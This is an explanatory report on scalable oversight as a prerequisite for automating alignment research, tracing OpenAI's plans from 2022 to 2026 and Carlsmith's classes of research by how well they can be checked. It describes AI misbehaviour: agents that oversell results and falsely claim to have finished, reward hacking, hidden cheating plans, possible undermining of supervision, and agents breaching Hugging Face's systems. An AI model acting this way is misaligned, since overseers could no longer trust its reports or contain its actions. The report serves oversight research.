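# Scalable Oversight as a Prerequisite for Automating Alignment Research

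## What scalable oversight and automated alignment research are

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Automated alignment research means having AI systems do much of the work of making later AI systems behave as people intend. Several AI laboratories plan to automate alignment research. Doing so requires a way to tell good AI-written research from research that only looks good, and scalable oversight is the main attempt to provide one.

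*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes the alignment problem as how to create agents that act in line with their users' intentions. In this report, alignment research means any work relevant to that problem, from new training methods to tests for dishonesty.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human help. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described training a roughly human-level alignment researcher and then asking it to work out how to align superintelligence. In March 2022, he had written about "a minimal viable product for alignment" (an alignment MVP) on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. An alignment MVP is an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts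 and is safe enough to use for it.

### Three research tasks

Some research problems are outcome-gradable, which means that a program can score the results against a measure chosen in advance. For example, a researcher who wants a model to stop flattering its users can change the training data and rerun a flattery benchmark to see whether the score improves. AI systems already do such work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, and Claude found fixes that raised the scores for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities.

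Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted it to capture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision. One safeguard is a held-out test, an evaluation that the researcher, human or AI, could not see or optimise against.

The interpretation of an experiment is harder to check. Suppose a team builds a "model organism", a model with a deliberately planted flaw, and shows that a new detector finds the flaw. Even if the code is correct and the statistics are sound, the team can be wrong to infer that the detector would work on a larger model in which nobody planted a flaw. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses nearly the same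 case as its example of a judgement that someone has to make and that can invalidate everything built on it.

Bowkis and colleagues use the term "overall safety assessment" for an estimate, drawn from a whole body of research, of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. The assessment may take the form of a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), but it could also be one expert's considered judgement.

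Researchers cannot test this directly, because nobody can responsibly place the model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and contrasts them with training an AI to make money, where a developer can start with a virtual trading wallet, move to a real one, and learn something at each step at a tolerable risk. In alignment, the tests that are safe to run rely on proxies that may not track what researchers care about.

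### Scalable oversight

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed somewhat since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training an agent whose behavior takes too long to evaluate often. Their cleaning robot should satisfy a user who spends a few hours inspecting the office, but no user will do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. The robot should also throw away candy wrappers but keep stray phones. It could tell which items to keep by asking people what they have lost, but it can only ask occasionally. They suggested studying agents that see their reward on only a small share of training episodes, such as a random 10%, while the experimenter grades them on all episodes. In this version of the problem, the person can judge the agent's behavior well but doesn't have time to do so for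 every example.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the focus from supervisors' limited time to their limited competence. It defined scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. This includes cases where the model knows things its supervisor does not, and cases where it is trying to mislead, so more hours of inspection would not be enough. This is the sense that matters for automated research. Google DeepMind calls the same programme "amplified oversight".

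*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out an awkward consequence of the later definition. If people by definition struggle to evaluate these tasks, it is unclear what an overseer should do when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to be misbehaving. The system may be at fault, or the overseer may have misunderstood.

Bowman and colleagues also ran an early test using sandwiching, a design based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Experimenters choose a task that a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. In this test, an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either specialised exam questions or questions about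 a 5,000-word story under a five-minute limit. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

The trial was small. Each task had 100 questions and results from four people, after the team excluded one participant per task who, without help, had outscored the model. The trial is decent evidence that plain conversation helps when a question has a settled answer. It does not show whether conversation helps with an overall safety assessment, which has no answer key.

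Most other proposals use AI systems more deliberately to help the human judge. The best known date from 2018.

**Debate.** *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human decides which one said the most true and useful things. If one debater recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited service exists. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

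Reward modelling trains an agent against a learned model of what its user approves of. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which the agent from one round helps the user evaluate the agent in the next. In one of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another agent helps review whether the experiments were sound and the write-up accurate. They left open whether small mistakes by the helper grow into larger ones in later rounds.

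In **iterated amplification**, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of the current AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, and the process repeats with the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed that this can work on five toy algorithmic problems. A hand-coded program split the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real research questions this way.

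### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues adopt, helps identify where these methods are needed. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, so evaluating the results takes judgement. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, even though hardly anyone can write down a rule for doing so.

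Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are the troublesome category because human judgement on them is *systematically* wrong. Pooling ten reviewers' verdicts helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but not if they share a blind spot, because they will then agree on the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Experiment and theory eventually corrected that mistake, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

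Researchers dispute how much alignment research falls into this category. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. Peer review provides some support for that claim. But Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that a yes-or-no answer is an exception because it is about as hard to check as to produce. They thought checking is again easier than producing once the user also demands an explanation. "Is this model safe?" is a yes-or-no question, so checking the answer depends heavily on whether people can evaluate the explanation that comes with it.

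AI systems already show signs of producing work that looks better than it is. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that they oversell results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. He is a researcher in the field, but this is his own experience as a user rather than a measurement.

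### Weak-to-strong supervision

The methods above try to make the supervisor better. A different approach accepts a poor supervisor and asks how much a capable model can learn from one anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study people supervising superhuman AI, and had no superhuman AI to study. So they put a small model in the human's place and a larger model in the place of the superhuman one. The procedure has three steps:

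1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The student might copy its supervisor's mistakes. Researchers hope that a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so even flawed labels are enough to draw it out. In the 2023 experiments, the students consistently outperformed their supervisors but usually fell well short of the ceiling.

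Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. In the notation of this section, the formula that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives for it is:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student closes 15 points of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that weak supervision worked as well as perfect supervision, 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative score means that it is worse.

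PGR is a ratio, so it does not show how large the gap is. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give a PGR of 0.5. Computing it requires correct labels for the ceiling model and for the final test. Experimenters have those labels today because they choose tasks with known answers, but they would not have them for the superhuman work that the experiment stands in for.

### The circularity, and what "prerequisite" means

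With PGR, part of the oversight problem can be graded by outcome, which makes it an attractive first job for automated researchers. Leike, by then at Anthropic, made this case in a post on X. He wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate, so his team had set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight. Progress there, he argued, would let them take on fuzzier problems, where people can give only weak supervision.

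Developers want AI researchers partly to solve oversight, but they need oversight to trust what those AI researchers produce. This is circular but not necessarily unworkable, because people can test methods now on a version of the oversight problem that has a clear score, then use the best one to supervise harder work later. The weak point is that a method that raised PGR on questions with known answers may not work on questions without them. No score can settle whether it will, so people have to judge that by interpreting the experiment.

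The claim that scalable oversight is a prerequisite for automating alignment research has two readings. On the strong reading, nobody should automate any alignment research until oversight works. On the weak reading, some automation can come first, but oversight has to work before AI systems take over the judgements that people cannot check.

The strong reading is difficult to defend because it would rule out experiments in which a script determines the outcome, and would prevent oversight researchers from using agents that could speed up their work. The weak reading fits the gradual handover that Bowkis and colleagues sketch. Early on, agents optimise metrics and build test environments while people set the targets and assemble the safety assessment. Later, the agents invent the metrics and increasingly write the assessment too, while people review the work roughly as a funding body reviews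 the results of a grant.

Even so, the weak reading leaves the exact stopping point unclear, and a laboratory could pass it without noticing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look well defined involve many small judgement calls. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and decide what counts as an instance, and those choices affect later conclusions about whether the experiment was valid.

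Instead of relying on oversight, developers might train an agent on a proxy task that is easier to check and count on the skill transferring to the task that matters. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design better ones. But to confirm the transfer, someone must either evaluate the real task, which again requires oversight, or understand generalization well enough to predict whether the skill will transfer.

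Much therefore depends on the details of each plan: what is checked, who or what checks it, and which errors would go unnoticed. In 2018, for example, Leike and colleagues imagined an AI agent that writes research papers. A person, helped by a second AI agent, would check whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the text was clear, novel and faithful to the results. Leike and colleagues warned that if this evaluation left out some aspect of the work, the writing agent may optimise that aspect in any direction.

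## OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, 2022–2026

OpenAI's plan began as two blog posts that Leike published on 29 March 2022. *Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback* is about oversight, and *A minimal viable product for alignment* is about automating alignment research, which depends on that oversight.

In the oversight post, Leike addressed a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), OpenAI's main method for aligning its language models. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This stops working once people can't tell which answer is better. For such tasks Leike favoured recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the answers.

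His argument for an alignment MVP was largely about labour. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and an AI researcher would let an organisation spend money on computing power and turn it into alignment progress. People could ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. The system could also be fairly limited. It would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful.

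The main drawback Leike saw was that an alignment MVP could also speed up AI development in general, perhaps by more than it speeds up alignment. Most empirical alignment work resembles ordinary machine learning research, so systems that automate the two would probably be similar in design. He expected developers to automate machine learning research anyway, and concluded that an alignment MVP might not change the overall pace of AI development.

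Both posts address whether people can recognise a good alignment proposal. Leike thought RLHF and recursive reward modelling might be enough to train an MVP if people can do this, perhaps with trusted AI help. He argued that if they can't, the field has the same trouble with human-written proposals, because nobody would know which ones to adopt.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who picks the most promising of a million machine-written proposals selects much more strongly for a promising appearance than someone who reads a colleague's paper. Commenters on the post raised roughly this objection, and Leike partly conceded it. He thought it unlikely that unaided people would reliably reject every bad proposal, but hoped that people with AI assistance could. He also pointed out that accepting a bad proposal is worse than rejecting a good one, because developers can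 generate more proposals but may build on a bad one they have accepted.

### The August 2022 approach

OpenAI made this its official approach five months later. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu listed three kinds of work: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research.

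The first part of the plan, training models with RLHF, was already working. People preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those of a model 100 times larger that was not. The RLHF training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. In a December 2022 post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike put the total at around 300,000 training episodes. At least for a chatbot, this was still few enough for people to have labelled every one by hand.

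For the second kind of work, OpenAI had several prototypes. One model summarised a book's chapters so that people who had not read the book could judge a summary of the whole. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links to support its factual claims. A third criticised its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms helped even with summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong. These results are encouraging, but they come from an easier problem. A reader can check a summary against the original text, but has no such text for checking a claim that a new training method will still work on a much more capable model.

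The third kind of work was still an aspiration because the models weren't capable enough. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected human researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI-written research, until AI systems did almost all the intellectual work. They believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", but the document contains no experiment on reviewing research. Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, later examined this claim by sorting alignment research according to how well people can check it.

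The three acknowledged that using AI assistants for evaluation might amplify subtle biases or inconsistencies in the assistants. They also warned that even the least capable model useful for alignment research might be dangerous without good alignment, in which case the plan would help little. They admitted that they had underemphasised robustness and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

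The document's commitment to oversight amounts to human review with AI assistance. OpenAI did not specify how much of the research people would review or what a reviewer would have to establish before the company acted on a result. This kind of review would not catch an error that misled both the reviewer and the AI assistant.

### The Superalignment plan

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a team to pursue this approach. The team would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured as of the announcement. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, run it at very large scale, and use it to align more capable systems one generation at a time.

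To align the first such researcher, they proposed three steps:

1. Find a training signal for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. AI systems would help to evaluate other AI systems, which is scalable oversight. The team would also study generalization, meaning how a model carries what it learned under supervision over to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the trained model, with automated searches for problematic behaviour and for problematic structures inside the network.
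3. Stress-test the whole pipeline by training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that the techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

Oversight came first because developers can't train a model to do good research unless they can score research, while validation and stress-testing only apply to a model that already exists. Leike said in his AXRP interview that RLHF could not provide the score because once a system does the work of millions of human researchers, people can't look at all of it in detail and will miss important bugs.

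The later steps could not make up for a bad training signal either. A model with no hidden goals might still learn to write persuasive papers with wrong conclusions. A search for problematic behaviour would catch this only if it could detect wrong conclusions, which again requires oversight. The stress tests, like model organisms, cover only flaws that somebody planted.

Leike's interview describes the automated researcher's work in more detail than the announcement. He divided the work into two groups of tasks. The first is standard machine learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, which he expected the industry to automate regardless. The second is specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. He saw automating this as his team's real job, partly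 because experts disagree so much about which directions are promising. He said AI systems would have to do 99% or 99.9% of all the tasks to produce a large gain, because the work left to people would otherwise hold up the rest.

Leike wanted to hand alignment research over to AI in small tasks. One task might be to write the code for an experiment, and another to read the results and suggest a next step. Developers would then chain the tasks together. A system that works this way doesn't need long-term goals, which makes it less worrying, but it would also be less capable than one trained on whole projects. Leike was willing to accept this limitation because an automated researcher used internally, unlike a commercial chatbot, doesn't have to beat a competitor's product.

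Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that even a small task like choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole problem. Leike replied that developers could put the broader goals in the prompt. He said they also would not need to wait for a project to finish before scoring a suggestion in training, because a person could judge right away whether it looked better than their own ideas. This keeps feedback fast, but a direction that looks excellent at the outset and fails two years later would earn the same reward as an equally promising one that succeeds.

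Filan also asked whether a system clever enough to do alignment research would already be dangerous. Leike called this an empirical question, saying developers could measure how good a model is at deception, or at copying its own weights off the company's servers, and compare that with how useful it is for research. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to the announcement that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training, which would invalidate the approach in a way that better reviewing could not fix.

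In another footnote, Leike and Sutskever counted the problem as solved only if their evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community. This is the strongest commitment to outside checking in the early documents, but it applied to the final solution. The announcement has no equivalent standard for the thousands of intermediate results that an automated researcher would produce. Leike expected some people to stay in the loop permanently and keep track of the AI systems' work at a high level, even after they could no longer follow all of it.

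### What the weak-to-strong experiments found

The team's best-known paper dealt with the generalization half of the first step. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues reported their weak-to-strong experiments, in which small models supervised larger ones. They used models of widely varying sizes from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling for ChatGPT, where a model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

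On the language datasets, a GPT-4 student trained in the ordinary way on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 reached a PGR of about 0.5. Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to penalize the student less for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor, which raised PGR to nearly 0.8.

Results were worse on the other two tasks. In chess, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of it. In reward modelling, PGR was usually around 0.1 and hardly ever above 0.2. Reward modelling is the most similar of the three tasks to judging research, since it involves comparing two open-ended answers with no answer key. It is only one task, but the method performed worst on it, and it is close to the work for which an automated alignment researcher would most need the method.

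Burns and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and named two ways in which their experiments differ from supervising superhuman AI. The first is that a future model, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, may be able to predict very easily what a human supervisor would say, errors included. The small models' errors may have been harder to imitate, which would make the experimental results too optimistic.

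The other difference is in what the student learned in pretraining. The internet has many examples of people classifying sentences and discussing chess, so the large models had probably learned these skills in a form that was easy to draw out. There are no written examples of superhuman alignment research, so even if a model has that ability, weak labels may not draw it out.

Six days after the paper appeared, Leike published a post on combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight. The two are complementary in principle, because scalable oversight uses AI assistance to improve the labels people can give, and generalization has to cover the tasks people still can't label reliably.

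### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, and expressed confidence in the company. Leike wrote on X that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to product launches.

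Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave it the promised 20% of computing power. The 2023 announcement set no schedule for providing it, so outsiders could not have noticed a shortfall in the first year. The reported shortfall hurts OpenAI's record on commitments, but it is little evidence for or against the technical plan, because nobody had tried that plan at anything near the intended scale.

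Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team and where AI agents were later given the task of improving PGR. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He considers it much easier to build a model that is as good at alignment research as humans are and that people trust to do it well, and he is more hopeful about this approach, which is still that of the 2022 plan.

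### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

OpenAI's next public targets for automated research dropped the word "alignment". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted on a company livestream that AI systems would work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and do more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) dates these targets to October 2025.

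By then OpenAI's rules also treated the same ability as a hazard. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) put AI self-improvement on the company's list of tracked risks, next to biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. A system that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that follows human direction and can finish clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI reasons that such a researcher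 can also do safety or alignment research.

That may well be true, but it reverses the 2022 priority. Leike wanted a system for alignment research and accepted that it might speed up everything else. OpenAI now wants a system that speeds up AI research generally, and alignment is one of the fields that should benefit. Whether it benefits enough depends on how much of the new labour goes to alignment, which the September figures don't show because they cover the whole research organisation.

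By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the company's public prices. The research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every eight-hour workday of human labour. As eWeek notes, this ratio measures the work handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It also gives a rough idea of how little time there is for review, since a researcher who spent all day checking agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent time.

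OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, from deciding what to work on through to communicating results. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. It has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning is still a tiny share. Leike expected in 2023 that everyone would automate machine learning engineering, and OpenAI has mostly done so. People still make the decisions about direction, which he thought his team would have to work to automate.

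The agents need a good deal of help even with bounded tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours. People had intervened at least once in more than half of those that the agents completed successfully. This is good evidence that the intern does not work alone, but it is a weaker measure of oversight, because an intervention could be anything from catching a serious error to changing a preference. If the number falls next year, the agents may have improved, or the researchers may be paying less attention.

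OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded, and counts only tasks for which it can find a true outcome. A failed build or a completed training run has such an outcome, but the interpretation of an ambiguous experiment often doesn't, so the success rate largely excludes that kind of task. The published trend therefore mainly covers crisp tasks, and it could improve steadily while agents' judgement on fuzzy tasks stayed poor.

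According to the report, several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues helped troubleshoot experiments. Attendance has fallen as agents have taken over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding sessions. This removes a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but it may also mean that fewer colleagues informally check an experiment while it is running.

OpenAI describes a broad role for people, who choose the research agenda, decide which findings deserve follow-up, and have the last word on scaling, pausing or deploying a system. But the report contains no procedure for judging results, such as a rule that someone must replicate a finding before others build on it. OpenAI also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI), where AI systems take over the development of their successors, and that it can't assume alignment will keep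 pace.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI made its most concrete promises about oversight after a security failure in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore slowed OpenAI's research much less than one would expect from the 59% drop alone.

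Later in September the company called for international technical standards. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) that OpenAI opposes fully autonomous RSI until the conditions for it are safe. The company proposed shared measures of progress towards RSI and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. Governments would decide whether to write the standards into law, and OpenAI did not want them to become a licensing system.

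On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

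The guidelines cover how models behave during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for reward hacking, and should use agents and manual review to clean up training data. They should also track whether models can tell they are being tested, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor agents live with a system that can pause a run before it leads to harm. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that can earn a better grade through its reasoning might learn to disguise it. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning runs, not deployment, so they do not directly cover a finished model that OpenAI's staff use as a research assistant.

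The guidelines are clearer than any of the earlier documents about who does the checking. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an account by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a review by several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The veto gives reviewers a real power that the earlier documents did not. But all of these reviewers are insiders, and some of them would be judging runs that their own departments want.

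IT之家 also reports a recommendation that developers should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including data it generated and work it graded, so that they can undo the effects. In automated research, the same records would help if an agent made an honest mistake that other agents then built on, but only after somebody had found the mistake.

OpenAI had earlier proposed safety cases, and by November it had introduced them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company wrote that it also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra,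 because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

During the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. It uses several layers of isolation and thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. Leike suggested in 2022 that an alignment researcher could work without the internet. His larger hope was for a system that people could trust enough to hand their research to. Containment limits the harm an agent can do directly, but it doesn't make the agent's conclusions trustworthy, and those conclusions still have effects outside the sandbox when researchers act on them.

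OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), calls for industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Pachocki published eight days earlier. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the test for the first threshold, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

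OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In research, mistakes are much harder to detect than unsafe behaviour. A monitor can flag a plan to cheat that an agent has written in its reasoning without understanding the experiment. But if the agent makes an honest error in interpreting its results, its reasoning will show no sign of deception, and the monitor will need to know enough about the subject to see that the conclusion is wrong.

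## Joe Carlsmith's sorting of alignment research by how well it can be checked

Leike, Schulman and Wu claimed in 2022 that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. But alignment research ranges from benchmark scores to arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, so the claim may be true of some of it and false of the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith sorted the research by how people check it. He is fairly optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or mathematical proof, and less so about work they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. He also argues that automating the first kind would help with the second.

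### Why an alignment MVP is the easier goal

Carlsmith takes the idea of an alignment MVP from Leike and compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the "humans-only path", people work out the whole solution themselves. On the other, they first build an alignment MVP and then use its labour. If people can manage the humans-only path, they can also build an MVP, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one, and weaker systems that qualify should be no harder to make safe. But people might be able to build an MVP and still need its help with everything after that.

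Even if both routes would work, Carlsmith expects the MVP route to be quicker, since AIs would do the research faster than people and developers could run many copies of them. He doubts the objection that making the MVP safe is nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence, because he expects superintelligent abilities to bring problems of their own. But an MVP that is only as good as the best human experts would have to solve those problems, and he accepts that expert-level research might not be enough, however much of it is done.

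He also separates an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. An MVP may still depend on human supervision. He thinks this need not slow the research much, because people could review results as they come out and step in only when they find a problem. This eases Leike's worry that the work left to people would hold up the rest. But other agents may already have built on a bad result by the time a reviewer gets to it.

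### Checking the work and checking where it came from

Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the physics, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. They can also look into the authors' reputations and the book's peer review, which is process-focused evaluation.

Most real checking mixes the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he easily could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Checks that work on an output alone are hard to find. Carlsmith suggests prime factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them together, no matter who supplied them.

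AI-written research may be harder to review than a colleague's paper of the same quality, partly because a reviewer usually has good reason to think the colleague is trying to get the right answer. An AI system trained on reviewers' approval may have learned to play to their biases or to cheat on their tests. Carlsmith adds a third problem, "cluelessness", where the reviewer can't tell what to make of the work. All three can occur without scheming. Scheming would raise the standard of checking needed, because reviewers would also have to catch deliberate sabotage.

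Carlsmith uses "scalable oversight" mainly for AI help with checking outputs. Besides debate, his list includes splitting an evaluation into small tasks, writing down explicit principles for AI evaluators to follow, and running a very thorough, expensive evaluation and then training a cheaper AI to imitate it. He isn't sure how much these methods can do. He doubts that a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, could judge new string theory research, even if they split up the work and listened to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might likewise be unable to judge superhuman research.

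This is an intuition rather than a result. Carlsmith cites a 2020 experiment by Ought, a research organisation, in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than giving them to one person, but those tasks are quite different from string theory. The trial by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, but an exam question requires much less understanding than a new theory does. Carlsmith also points out that an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, so the people checking its work would be closer to physicists reviewing a peer than to crowdworkers reviewing a physicist.

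Process-focused evaluation matters more when people can't judge the output. Researchers can study how a model behaves across many situations, or examine its internals for signs of its goals. Either way, they want to know whether good behaviour on tasks they can check will carry over to tasks they can't.

### Three classes of research

Carlsmith's classes depend on how people judge an answer, however much ingenuity it took to find.

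**Number-go-up** research is judged only by whether one clear metric improves. His standard example is a language model's error at predicting internet text. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment research. For instance, Burns and colleagues asked whether a change to the training objective would raise PGR, which a script can check by computing PGR with and without the change. An agent could try hundreds of such changes, and nobody would have to follow its reasoning to see which scored best, as long as it had no access to the test labels.

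In **normal science**, people also ask whether an experiment was well designed, what the results mean and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks physics and biology have a good record of answering them. He credits researchers' ability to test their ideas against new data and to check mathematics fairly well. Fields that lack these advantages have more trouble. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

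One of Carlsmith's examples from alignment is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning sometimes includes a plan to cheat. The experiment tested whether training a model not to write such plans also stops it from cheating. It found that the model left the plans out of its reasoning but continued to cheat. A reviewer can judge the finding by looking at how the team counted cheating, then repeating the experiment with other tasks and models.

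Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this class and thinks it has some advantages over other sciences. Researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model. Their experiments run at the speed of a computer and often need less computing power than experiments on capabilities.

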